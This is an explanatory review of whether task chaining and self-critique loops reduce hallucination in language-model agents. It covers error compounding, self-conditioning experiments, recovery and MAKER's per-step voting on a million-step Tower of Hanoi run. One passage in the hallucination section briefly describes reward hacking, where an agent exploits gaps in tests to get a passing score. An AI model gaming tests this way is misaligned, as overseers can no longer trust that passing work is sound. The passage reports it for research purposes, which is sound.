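# Task chaining and self-critique in language-model agents: do they reduce hallucination?

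## What chained agents and self-critique loops are, and what counts as a hallucination

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a web search, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text. The cycle repeats until something stops it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input, calls the tools, tracks progress and schedules checks.

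Builders of agents often add task chaining and self-critique to this loop. Task chaining, also called decomposition, splits a goal into sub-tasks done in order, each using the results of earlier ones. In a self-critique loop, the model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, once or repeatedly. Builders hope that both will reduce hallucination, but studies since 2022 have had mixed results. A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by anything the model has read or observed, or an action based on such a statement.

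### One job done three ways

Suppose a user wants to know how many ferry passengers three ports, A, B and C, handled in 2024, added together, in one paragraph with a source for each figure. Say the true counts are 4.2, 2.9 and 1.4 million, which makes 8.5 million. (The ports and the numbers are invented.)

A single call uses the least compute. The model receives the request and writes the paragraph without searching for anything. The figure for port B and the source cited for it both come from what the model learned in training, though the paragraph may still be right.

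A chain takes about a dozen steps. In step 1 the model writes a plan to find the numbers for ports A, B and C, add them and write the paragraph. Each search then takes three steps, in which the model words a query, picks a page from the results and notes the number it finds there. Steps 2 to 4 cover port A, steps 5 to 7 cover port B and steps 8 to 10 cover port C. The model adds the numbers in step 11 and writes the paragraph in step 12.

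A critique loop adds two steps to the end. In step 13 the model gets the paragraph back with an instruction to look for mistakes, and in step 14 it rewrites the paragraph based on what it found. The harness can repeat these two steps until the critique finds no mistakes or the loop reaches a set limit. It can also add a critique earlier, such as after each search.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Whatever a later call needs has to be in its context, the text it receives, and the harness decides what goes in:

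| Step | What the model receives | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Plan (1) | the request | a list of sub-tasks |
| Find a figure (2–10) | the request, the current sub-task, earlier results, search results and pages | a number, its year and the address of the page |
| Add (11) | three numbers | a total |
| Write (12) | the request, the numbers, the addresses, the total | a draft |
| Critique (13) | the request and the draft, and the fetched pages if the builder includes them | a list of problems |
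| Revise (14) | the request, the draft, the list of problems | a new draft |

Each step passes on little information. After step 7, only one number, a year and an address remain from port B's web page. If the agent recorded the 2023 count as the 2024 count, nothing in step 11 or 12 can reveal the error.

The condition in the critique row matters because the term "self-critique" covers two set-ups, and experiments on one tell us little about the other. A critic that sees only the request and the draft has no new information, and *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this intrinsic self-correction. A critic that also gets the fetched pages has external feedback, meaning information the model did not produce itself.

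### False against the world, or unsupported by the text

A single answer can be judged on its correctness and on its adherence to the input, which *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) calls factuality and faithfulness. An answer can easily meet one standard and not the other. If the correct figure for port B is 2.9 million but the port's own page misprints it as 2.7 million, an agent that copies the page is faithful but wrong. An agent that writes 2.9 million from memory and cites the page is correct but unfaithful, and a reader who follows the link will not find that number there.

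The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) lists a further kind of hallucination, in which output contradicts what the model itself wrote earlier. This is unusual in a single short answer but a common risk in a chain, where most of the context may be the model's own earlier output.

An agent's actions can also be hallucinations. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) count an action as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the run or what the agent currently observes. In one of their cases, an agent in a simulated workplace had to message several colleagues about their passwords. After finishing with Mike Chen, it tried to switch to Mark Johnson's chat, but its click command was malformed and Mike's chat stayed open. The agent went on as though the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

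How often this happens depends heavily on the model. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, on live websites, giving it a list of the available actions at every page. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. Typically, it tried to use a "Search" or "Explore" element that the page did not have. Qwen2.5-7B is a weak model, so this figure is not an estimate of the rate for current models.

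In programming, a hallucination tends to be an invented assumption. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) gives two examples: code that calls a nonexistent software interface, and an agent that makes up a business rule, such as silently dropping duplicate refund requests. The paper distinguishes these from reward hacking, where an agent exploits a gap in the tests to get a passing score. The distinction is useful when designing a critic, because running the code immediately exposes a nonexistent interface, while a reward hack by definition passes the tests.

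### Where a hallucination can enter a run

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed classification of hallucinations across a whole run in *AgentHallu*. They collected 693 runs from seven agent frameworks, 443 of them hallucinated, and derived five categories with 14 sub-categories from a pilot set of 140 runs. Each category has an easy counterpart in the ports job.

- Planning hallucinations put an invented fact or a misdirected sub-task into the plan. The agent's plan says that one company runs all three ports, so every search goes to that company's website. In one of the AgentHallu runs the agent had to find out who published a paper, wrote "Elsevier" into its plan before searching for anything, and ended up answering Elsevier.
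- Retrieval hallucinations come from a badly worded query, a page with wrong content or a summary that distorts a good page. The query for port B leaves out the year, and the agent takes 2.6 million, the count for 2023, from a search snippet. An agent in the benchmark relied on a snippet according to which Sweden won no bronze medals at the 1956 Summer Olympics. Sweden won six.
- Reasoning hallucinations start from sound material and go wrong in the inference or the arithmetic. The agent adds 4.2, 2.9 and 1.4 and gets 8.7. Liu and colleagues show a run that correctly reached 0.3888 and then wrote it as the fraction 19424/49905, when it should have been 243/625.
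- Human-interaction hallucinations begin with a person. The agent cannot find port C's figure and asks the user, who replies "about two million" from memory, and that goes into the total. In the benchmark's example a user told the agent that a bird in a video was a king penguin. It was a rockhopper.
- Tool-use hallucinations cover a missing tool call, a needless one, wrong arguments, and parallel calls that conflict. The agent never opens port C's page and cites it all the same. In the published case an agent called a function to release a brake pedal, which the task did not require and its plan did not include.

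The categories overlap. A query without a year is classed as a retrieval error, but it could also be called a tool call with a wrong argument. Annotators agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run contained a hallucination, but only 81.9% of the time on the category before discussion. The category sizes don't show how common each kind is in practice, because Liu and colleagues deliberately balanced them.

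A query without a year in step 5 leads to a wrong number in steps 7, 11 and 12, so we need a rule for which step to blame. Under their counterfactual rule, a step is a candidate if replacing it with its correct version and letting the run continue from there produces the right final answer. If there are several candidates, the earliest is responsible, which in the ports job is step 5. Finding the responsible step automatically is hard, and the best of 13 models located it in only 41.1% of hallucinated runs. The rule works cleanly when there is one decisive mistake. If the agent also adds wrongly in step 11, correcting step 5 fixes the final answer only if the agent happens to add correctly in the rerun.

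### Hallucinations, other errors, and the failures they cause

AgentHallu counts any run that ends in a plausible but wrong answer as hallucinated. This merges being wrong with making something up, which a builder has to keep apart. Suppose port C publishes a provisional count and a final one, both clearly labelled, and the agent picks the provisional one. The total is wrong, yet every statement in the run has a source. Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones, and would classify this one as wrong but not hallucinated.

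The AgentHallu test is also too lenient because it checks only the final answer. An agent that reaches 8.5 million passes even if it made up its source for port C. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) applies a stricter test to each step. Every entity, value and claim must be consistent with the evidence at that point, with known facts and with the agent's assigned role. The stricter test is the right one for a job whose output is a sourced paragraph.

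Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to their origin, and the results show how much the choice of definition matters. Wrong decisions made on adequate information were the largest group, at 42%. Fabrications made up 26% and misread or dropped observations another 11%, while the rest came from garbled hand-offs, faulty interfaces, defective briefs and similar problems. A method that removed every fabrication and every misread or dropped observation would leave the original fault in place in well over half of these runs. The percentages are rough because a language model did the annotation, no human has yet checked a sample of it, and nearly all the runs come from two multi-agent systems.

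The same study borrows a distinction from dependable computing between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the candidate cause, an error is the resulting deviation in the agent's state, and a failure is a breach of what the agent was supposed to deliver. In the ports job, the fault is the query without a year, the error is the 2.6 million in the notes, and the failure is the published total of 8.2 million. Faults in the study entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and visible symptoms appeared a median of 5.5 steps later. A critic that reads only the final paragraph sees the failure, some steps after the fault.

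### Where the methods came from

Chaining began as a way of writing prompts. The usual technique in 2022 was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before the answer. It worked poorly on problems harder than the examples in the prompt. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had the model first list easier subproblems and then solve them in order, adding each answer to the next prompt. On SCAN, a test of translating commands into action sequences, this raised accuracy on sequences longer than the examples from 16.2% to 99.7%.

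*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) made the idea more like software. A decomposer prompt issues sub-tasks, separate handlers solve them, and a controller passes inputs and outputs between them. This modular design was meant to let a builder debug a weak handler on its own, split it further or replace it with a search engine.

In decomposed prompting, the model already chose each sub-task based on earlier answers. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, applied the same principle to actions, such as searches and moves in a text game, in a cycle of thought, action and observation. A thought is text that changes nothing outside the model but stays in the context for later steps. ReAct was expected to reduce hallucination because the model could look facts up on Wikipedia. In a hand-labelled sample of question-answering failures, hallucination accounted for none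 of ReAct's failures and 56% of chain-of-thought's. However, reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of chain-of-thought's, often because the model using ReAct got stuck repeating itself. Overall accuracy on those questions was slightly lower with ReAct, at 27.4%, than with chain-of-thought, at 29.4%. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) also disputes the original explanation for ReAct's gains in planning, attributing them to close similarity between the prompt's examples and the task.

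Two of the best-known self-critique methods appeared in March 2023, though the idea is older. One of them, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), aims to improve output without extra training. A single model writes a draft, gives feedback that should name a specific passage and a specific change, and revises with all earlier drafts and feedback in view. It repeats the feedback and revision for at most four rounds. The paper reports an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks, but almost no gain in mathematics.

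*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent designed to learn from its failures across attempts. An actor tries the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component writes a short lesson that goes into the context of the next attempt. The evaluator's signal often came from outside the model. For example, in the household-task experiments, a hand-written rule could trigger a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 actions.

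Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, an agent meant to pursue a user's goal on its own, on 30 March 2023. It combined task chaining and self-criticism in one program. *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, reconstructs the prompt. The prompt lists goals and commands, includes the instruction "Constructively self-criticize your big-picture behavior constantly", and specifies a reply format with one field for a plan and another for criticism. In the sample run, about writing a story on flowers, the criticism field contained advice such as avoiding clichés. It contained nothing about a real fault in the run, which was that the agent researched the meanings of flowers and then started a helper agent without passing on the research. The poster, who found the fault by reading the prompts, doubted that the criticism field was needed at all.

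### The two hopes

Chaining is based on the hope that smaller steps are easier to get right, and some evidence supports this. Khot and colleagues found that the GPT-3 model they used struggled to pick out a given letter of a word, such as the fourth, so they split the job into listing the letters with their positions and then reading off the right one. But splitting a task also means combining the results, which can introduce errors. When Zhou and colleagues had a model string together the last letters of twelve words, least-to-most prompting raised accuracy from 31.8% to 74.0%. Most of the remaining mistakes came from dropping or doubling a letter while joining them, and very few from getting a last letter wrong.

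Self-critique rests on the hope that checking is easier than writing. For people, it often is. Finding port B's passenger count may take ten minutes, while comparing it with an open page takes seconds. Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer in the first place. One possible reply is that some mistakes are easier to see in a finished draft, such as a sum that does not add up. But this doesn't help with port B's count. If the draft gives 2.6 million for 2024 and the page is not in the critic's context, the critic can compare the number only with what the same model already had when it wrote the draft.

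## How errors add up over a chain of steps

Smaller steps may be easier to get right, but a chain has more of them, and a single wrong one can spoil the result. The ports job takes twelve steps as a chain and one as a single call. Whether the chain is safer depends on how accurate each step is and what happens after a step goes wrong.

### The basic arithmetic

Let p be the step accuracy, the probability that the agent does a single step correctly. If p is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake, a chain of s steps succeeds with probability p^s. With p = 0.99, the twelve-step ports job succeeds 89% of the time, and a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time.

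The formula also gives the chain length s that an agent can complete with a chosen probability q. Setting p^s = q and taking logarithms gives s = ln(q)/ln(p). For q = 0.5, this is about 69 steps when p = 0.99 (0.693/0.01005) and about 693 when p = 0.999.

| Step accuracy | Success over 12 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
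| 95% | 54% | 0.6% | 14 | 2 |
| 99% | 89% | 37% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 98.8% | 90% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

At high accuracy, cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets an agent complete a chain about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this is why progress can look slower than it is. A rise in step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely shows on a test of single steps, but it raises the chain length an agent can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693. If a job has to succeed 90% of the time, an agent with 99% step accuracy can be trusted with only about 10 steps (last column).

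Small differences in success rate per step still compound in 2026 models. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, tested six models on 105 long tasks in a computer terminal, most divided into six segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed a segment 88% of the time on average, and GLM-5.3-Flash 74%. Over six segments, their success rates were 47% and 16%. The averages are geometric means, so multiplying them over six segments gives the six-segment result by definition. These numbers therefore illustrate the formula but don't test its assumptions.

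The same study shows why the length of a log is a poor value for s. The researchers told two models that they had a fixed number of turns, and recorded the smallest limit at which either model could pass each task. TMax, a set of automatically generated terminal tasks, had a reported average of 16.3 turns. Yet nearly nine in ten of the solved TMax tasks needed only one turn, because a model could write every command at once without reading any output. Among tasks written or reviewed by people, those that needed more turns in sequence had lower pass rates with other models, even when the amount of work was equal. Adding the raw turn count did not improve the prediction of pass rates. A better value for s is the number of decisions that depend on an earlier result.

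### The running-sum experiment

An agent can fail a long task because its plan is bad or it lacks some knowledge. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that removes both causes. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with only the new total. The words supply the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the model just has to carry out the steps.

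The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest almost always got the first turn right. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. By the formula, its average accuracy per step was below about 95.5%, well short of its near-perfect accuracy on the first turn.

An error can carry into later steps, as when the total in the ports job includes a wrong count for port B. It can also make the model less accurate on the steps that follow. Sinha and colleagues isolated the loss of accuracy by scoring each turn on whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This score would stay level if p were constant, but it fell as the runs went on.

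The model could have become less accurate because the context grows with every turn, and models often do worse with long contexts. Or the mistakes in its earlier replies may have influenced it. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers in the chat history with a set in which a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, a drop that only length can explain. Planting more errors in a history of the same length lowered accuracy at turn 100 further. This additional loss is the self-conditioning effect, in which a model errs more after seeing its own errors. Larger models avoided only the loss from length. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too got worse as the share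 of planted errors rose.

The suggested cause is that training teaches a model to continue its context in the most likely way, and after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely. The experiment shows the effect but does not confirm this explanation. It is also uncertain how much the effect matters outside the laboratory. The researchers manually reviewed failed runs on three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, but deciding whether a step in those tasks was wrong often requires judgement.

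### Two earlier findings

In 2023 Muru Zhang, Ofir Press and colleagues described a similar pattern within a single answer and called it hallucination snowballing. A model that starts with a false answer will produce further false claims to support it. For example, after wrongly answering that a number is not prime, a model may list false factors for it.

Letting the model reason before it answers removes the premature "no", but the reasoning is itself a chain of steps. *FoE* (2026) describes errors in long reasoning as a forest of trees. A wrong value or assumption enters the text, later steps reuse it, and each reuse can produce more errors. Correcting the root error mostly stops this growth, but correcting a later one usually doesn't, because the root is still in the context.

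The other early finding is the compositionality gap, which *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) defines as the difference between a model's success rate on a whole task and the product of its success rates on the parts taken alone. If a model gets each of two parts right 90% of the time, the product is 81%, so a 60% success rate on the combined task means a gap of 21 points. Research from 2023 found such a gap in questions that require combining two facts, and it persisted in larger models. The running-sum task also has a gap. The models were almost perfect when they only looked up numbers or only added them, and made most of their mistakes when they had to do both and keep a total.

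More recent results show that combining steps can also help. Pushkin and Abbé had models predict eight moves at a time in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. When GPT-5.2 got the first move right, it tended to get the later ones right too. It also solved some hard moves in the middle of a sequence that it got wrong when they came first. Correct steps in the context can therefore raise accuracy on later steps, just as errors can lower it.

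### Models that reason before answering

Self-conditioning largely disappeared in models trained to reason before they answer. With thinking mode on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not protect the Gemma3 models in the same way. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern. They also point out that the harness deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn starts afresh.

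Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could complete in one reply. The researchers looked for the longest list of words that a model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. Among the reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula applied, the first two results would correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95%. These results do not show that an agent could make 2,176 separate tool calls without failing, and all three models are now well behind the best.

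Wrong material in the context can still mislead reasoning models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem and told them to check each solution before solving the problem themselves. On hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one incorrect solution cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed on these problems (88.8% to 88.1%) but fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on problems from the following year. Each set had at most 13 problems, so the small changes for GPT-5 are uncertain. Most of the open models stayed well below their normal accuracy even when told that the solution was wrong.

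These results may be consistent with the running-sum experiment, where the planted errors were totals without any working. A full worked solution gives the model a line of reasoning to follow. In a number puzzle, attempts made after seeing a wrong solution were measurably closer to it in structure than attempts made without it. An agent's context usually contains plans and explanations as well as numbers, so its risk is probably closer to the one Cheng and colleagues measured.

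In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a text, in 196 dependent tool calls. Exact tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four numbers correctly from call to call. At 99% step accuracy, the formula predicts success in 14% of runs. The model got the fingerprint right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one, which implies a step accuracy of about 99.75%. Another 71 runs ended without an answer, some because the researchers aborted them during development. If all of these count as failures, success falls to 20% and the implied step accuracy to 99.2%.

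The errors also clustered. Seven of the long runs skipped rounds 40 to 47 of the 64, and none of the successful runs did. Deleting the model's reasoning between calls made the success rate collapse, although it may have helped in the running-sum task. Moving the reasoning into the visible reply did not restore the success rate. Builders therefore cannot assume that a shorter history is safer without testing it on the model they use.

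### Do errors cluster in real runs?

Researchers can't cleanly plant errors in real agent runs, but people can label each step as right or wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, and most of these runs had a human-checked label for every step. In software engineering, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong step. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

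When errors cluster this much, more runs are error-free than p^s would give, and the other runs go wrong repeatedly. With the software-engineering figures, about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If these errors were independent, about 25% of 28-step runs would be error-free. Because they cluster, about 43% are.

These rates do not prove that one error causes the next, since a hard task can produce both. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) tried to account for task difficulty by comparing repeated runs of the same model on the same task. For each task, Lee listed the tools that most successful runs had used and treated calls to any other tool as off the path. One such call raised the chance that the next would also be off the path by 22.7 percentage points. But an unusual tool is not necessarily a mistake, and a harmless detour can take several calls, so the planted-error experiments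 remain the better evidence of cause.

Researchers have also inferred failure rates from task length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents have a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would then succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord later withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis indicated that the risk falls during a task.

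That seems to contradict the evidence that earlier errors make later ones more likely, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that such data cannot settle the question. If half of all tasks have a constant accuracy of 99% per step and the other half 90%, then 5.5% of runs fail at the first step. By step 21, most runs of the harder tasks have failed, and only about 2.2% of the remaining runs fail at that step. The risk therefore appears to decline, although it is constant within every task.

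### When a run can recover

The assumption that no run recovers is too strict. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of cases after a first mistake. Recovery was much more common in software engineering than in computer use, which the researchers attribute to feedback such as failing tests. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation, but ordinary models recovered more often on a test of logical pattern-matching.

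Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much recovery matters. A run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without failing. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do. The percentages are invented, but they show that better recovery can prevent many failures even when individual steps are no more accurate.

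To recover from an error, a model needs something that contradicts the error. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, number each record in a long list. Partway through, Serval added 10 to the number in one of the model's earlier replies. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When each message was preceded by an exact reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. This is one small model on an easy task, but larger models also benefit from being given the current state. In *When Context Changes* (2026), frontier reasoning models failed to work out the current state of a system from a full history of 2,048 operations, but did far better when given a snapshot of that state.

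### What follows for a builder

A chain helps only if it makes each step more accurate, keeps errors out of the context for later steps or allows recovery from errors. If a model does a task in one step with 90% accuracy, splitting it into three steps improves accuracy only if each step is more than 96.5% accurate, because 0.965 cubed is about 0.9. The model has to reach that accuracy when working from the results of earlier steps, and testing each step separately can overestimate this because of the compositionality gap.

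The harness can keep some errors out of the context. Sinha and colleagues found that showing non-thinking models only the most recent turns reduced self-conditioning. This worked because the models needed only the latest total. Limiting the turns does not correct inherited errors, such as port B's wrong count. Software can also keep an exact record of what it can count or calculate, such as which ports are finished.

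Asking the model to recheck its work is a less dependable way to recover from errors. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total at every turn. The Gemma3 models improved at first but filled their context sooner and then did worse, while the Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Splitting the work into isolated steps can even prevent recovery. As Pushkin and Abbé note, a model given only the current state at each step has no history to show that the state is wrong. Voting on each step does not help when the model gets the same hard step wrong every time.

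If a check repairs half of the wrong steps and leaves the right ones alone, step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5%, and a chain can run for 138 steps instead of 69 before its chance of success falls to half. In the ports job, the natural place for a check is right after each search, while the page is still open and before any later step has used the number.

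## Splitting a task into the smallest steps and voting on each one

The harness can check a step without a critique by asking the model for the same step several times and keeping the most common answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method to carry out more than a million dependent steps without a mistake, the strongest result in favour of chaining. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks has to move from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without a larger disk ever sitting on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Reasoning models of 2025 that had to write out every move in one reply managed five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), and their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

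### How MAKER works

In MAKER, every move is a separate step. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It replies with the next move and the resulting position, which the harness passes to the next step. No call includes the history of the run, so the self-conditioning described in the previous section cannot occur.

The harness samples the model several times for each step. Replies count as votes for the same answer only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly. Voting stops when one answer is k votes ahead of every other answer.

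The harness discards any reply that is too long or breaks the required format, and requests a new one. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging. Developers more often try to repair a badly formatted reply. Red-flagging discards it because early experiments suggested that when a model got the format wrong, its reasoning had often gone wrong well before that point.

### The arithmetic of voting

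Suppose a single reply is right with probability p, and every wrong reply gives the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because wrong votes that are spread over several answers are easier to beat. The probability that the right answer wins the vote is then

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

To see why, suppose k = 3 and the votes come in as right, wrong, right, right, right, so the right answer wins four to one. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins four to one. The original sequence has three more right votes than the swapped one, so it is more likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^3. The same factor applies to every sequence and its swapped version, so the odds that the vote picks the right answer are the odds that a single reply is right, raised to the power k. With p = 0.99, the odds of being right are 99 to 1 for a single reply and about 970,000 to 1 for an answer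 that wins by three votes.

A chain of s steps succeeds only if every vote does. If p is the same at every step and errors are independent, the probability is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

The table applies these formulas to the 20-disk puzzle. Its last column gives the average number of valid replies a step needs, about k/(2p − 1) under the same theory.

| Accuracy of one reply | Success with k = 3 | Success with k = 4 | Smallest k for 95% success | Average replies per step at that k |
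|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 34% | 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 95% | almost 0 | 0.03% | 6 | 6.7 |
| 90% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 42 | 210 |

Without voting, even 99.9% accuracy per step would give practically no chance of finishing the task. With voting, nearly every step at that accuracy ends after three replies, but steps need many more replies as accuracy falls toward 50%.

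The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. At p = 0.99, each extra vote in the lead divides the error rate per step by 99, so a chain 99 times as long needs a lead of five votes instead of four for the same chance of success. To finish with probability t, a long chain of s steps needs a lead k of about ln(s/(−ln t)) / ln(p/(1 − p)), rounded up. Because the votes per step grow with ln(s), the total number of votes grows with s·ln(s).

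### Why larger sub-tasks cost more

A builder could ask for m moves per call instead of one. Two replies would then count as votes for the same answer only if they agreed on all m moves, which becomes rare as m grows. Under MAKER's assumptions, batching moves this way multiplies the cost of the whole job by about 1/p^(m−1), which grows exponentially with m. With p = 0.99, the factor is 1.1 for 10 moves per call, 2.7 for 100 and about 23,000 for 1,000. The required k falls slightly because there are fewer votes to win, but this saving is small compared with a factor of 23,000.

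Going down to a single move per call is not always essential. In theory, ten moves per call cost only about 9% more at 99% accuracy, but 2.6 times as much at 90%. The formula also assumes that a call's cost is proportional to the number of moves in it. In practice the model has to read the instructions again on every call, so a builder with a long prompt and an accurate model might save money by grouping a few steps.

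### The million-step run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a random sample of single moves. Accuracy hardly changed as the number of disks grew, which is necessary for the method to scale. Small models without reasoning made errors about as often as more advanced reasoning models. The researchers then projected the cost of the full run with each model. Among the proprietary models, gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost, although OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano was the cheapest per token and o3-mini made the fewest errors. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, with k = 3 and a limit of 750 tokens per reply.

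The system made no errors in 1,048,575 steps. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, so those three rounds accounted for nearly all the cost. The run would also have succeeded under a weaker rule that accepts the first answer to reach three votes.

Step 10,241 took 18 rounds. The model had to move disk 2 from the third peg to the second, which held only disk 13. In the wrong replies, it read the list of disks on the third peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto the third peg. These replies agreed on the move but wrote down the resulting position in two different ways, so they counted as votes for two different answers. Requiring the model to write out the position may have helped the right answer by splitting the wrong votes. The right answer's lead kept growing in additional votes taken after the decision.

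Calibration on a random sample can easily miss a step that the model consistently gets wrong. When gpt-4.1-mini was run twice on the same 10,000 sampled steps, it got no step wrong both times, which suggested that its errors were independent. But a sample of that size has only about a 1% chance of including any particular step out of a million.

Discarding bad replies helped mainly by reducing repeated errors. The researchers let replies run to 2,048 tokens in the first two rounds and counted the steps on which both votes were wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been at most one or two such steps. There were many more when the harness accepted long replies and repaired their format, and fewer when it discarded them. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model missed that disk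 1 was on top of disk 2, found three legal moves although the instructions specified exactly one, and kept repeating the same reasoning until it hit the token limit.

The format check in red-flagging required only that the three lists contain each of the 20 disks once, and no other red flag tested whether the position was legal. Both wrong answers at step 10,241 passed the format check, although they put a larger disk on a smaller one. A few lines of code could have rejected them. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, likewise classes MAKER's voting as random redundancy rather than a fixed rule that settles the answer. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model no tools because they wanted to measure the model itself. Builders of practical systems have no such reason to avoid tools, so a fixed rule is the better choice wherever one exists.

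### What the model did not have to work out

The prompt contained the complete strategy. If the previous move did not involve disk 1, the model had to move disk 1 one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that did not involve disk 1. This strategy solves the puzzle for any even number of disks. The researchers had also decided in advance that each step would be one move, and they specified exactly how to write the move and the position.

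Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to separate execution from insight, meaning the ability to find a plan. Most of the puzzle's difficulty is in finding the plan, which a short program can then carry out. The run shows that voting can make a model follow a known procedure almost perfectly for a very long time, but it does not test whether the model can find the procedure.

### Steps that stay wrong

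Even with a complete strategy, the method depends on the right answer getting more votes than any wrong one at every step. If p falls below one half and the wrong replies agree, voting lowers accuracy. With p = 0.4 and k = 3, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + 1.5^3), or 23%, whereas a single reply would be right 40% of the time. Raising k to 10 lowers the probability to 1.7%. With k = 3, one such step limits the whole chain's chance of success to 23%, however accurate the model is on the other steps.

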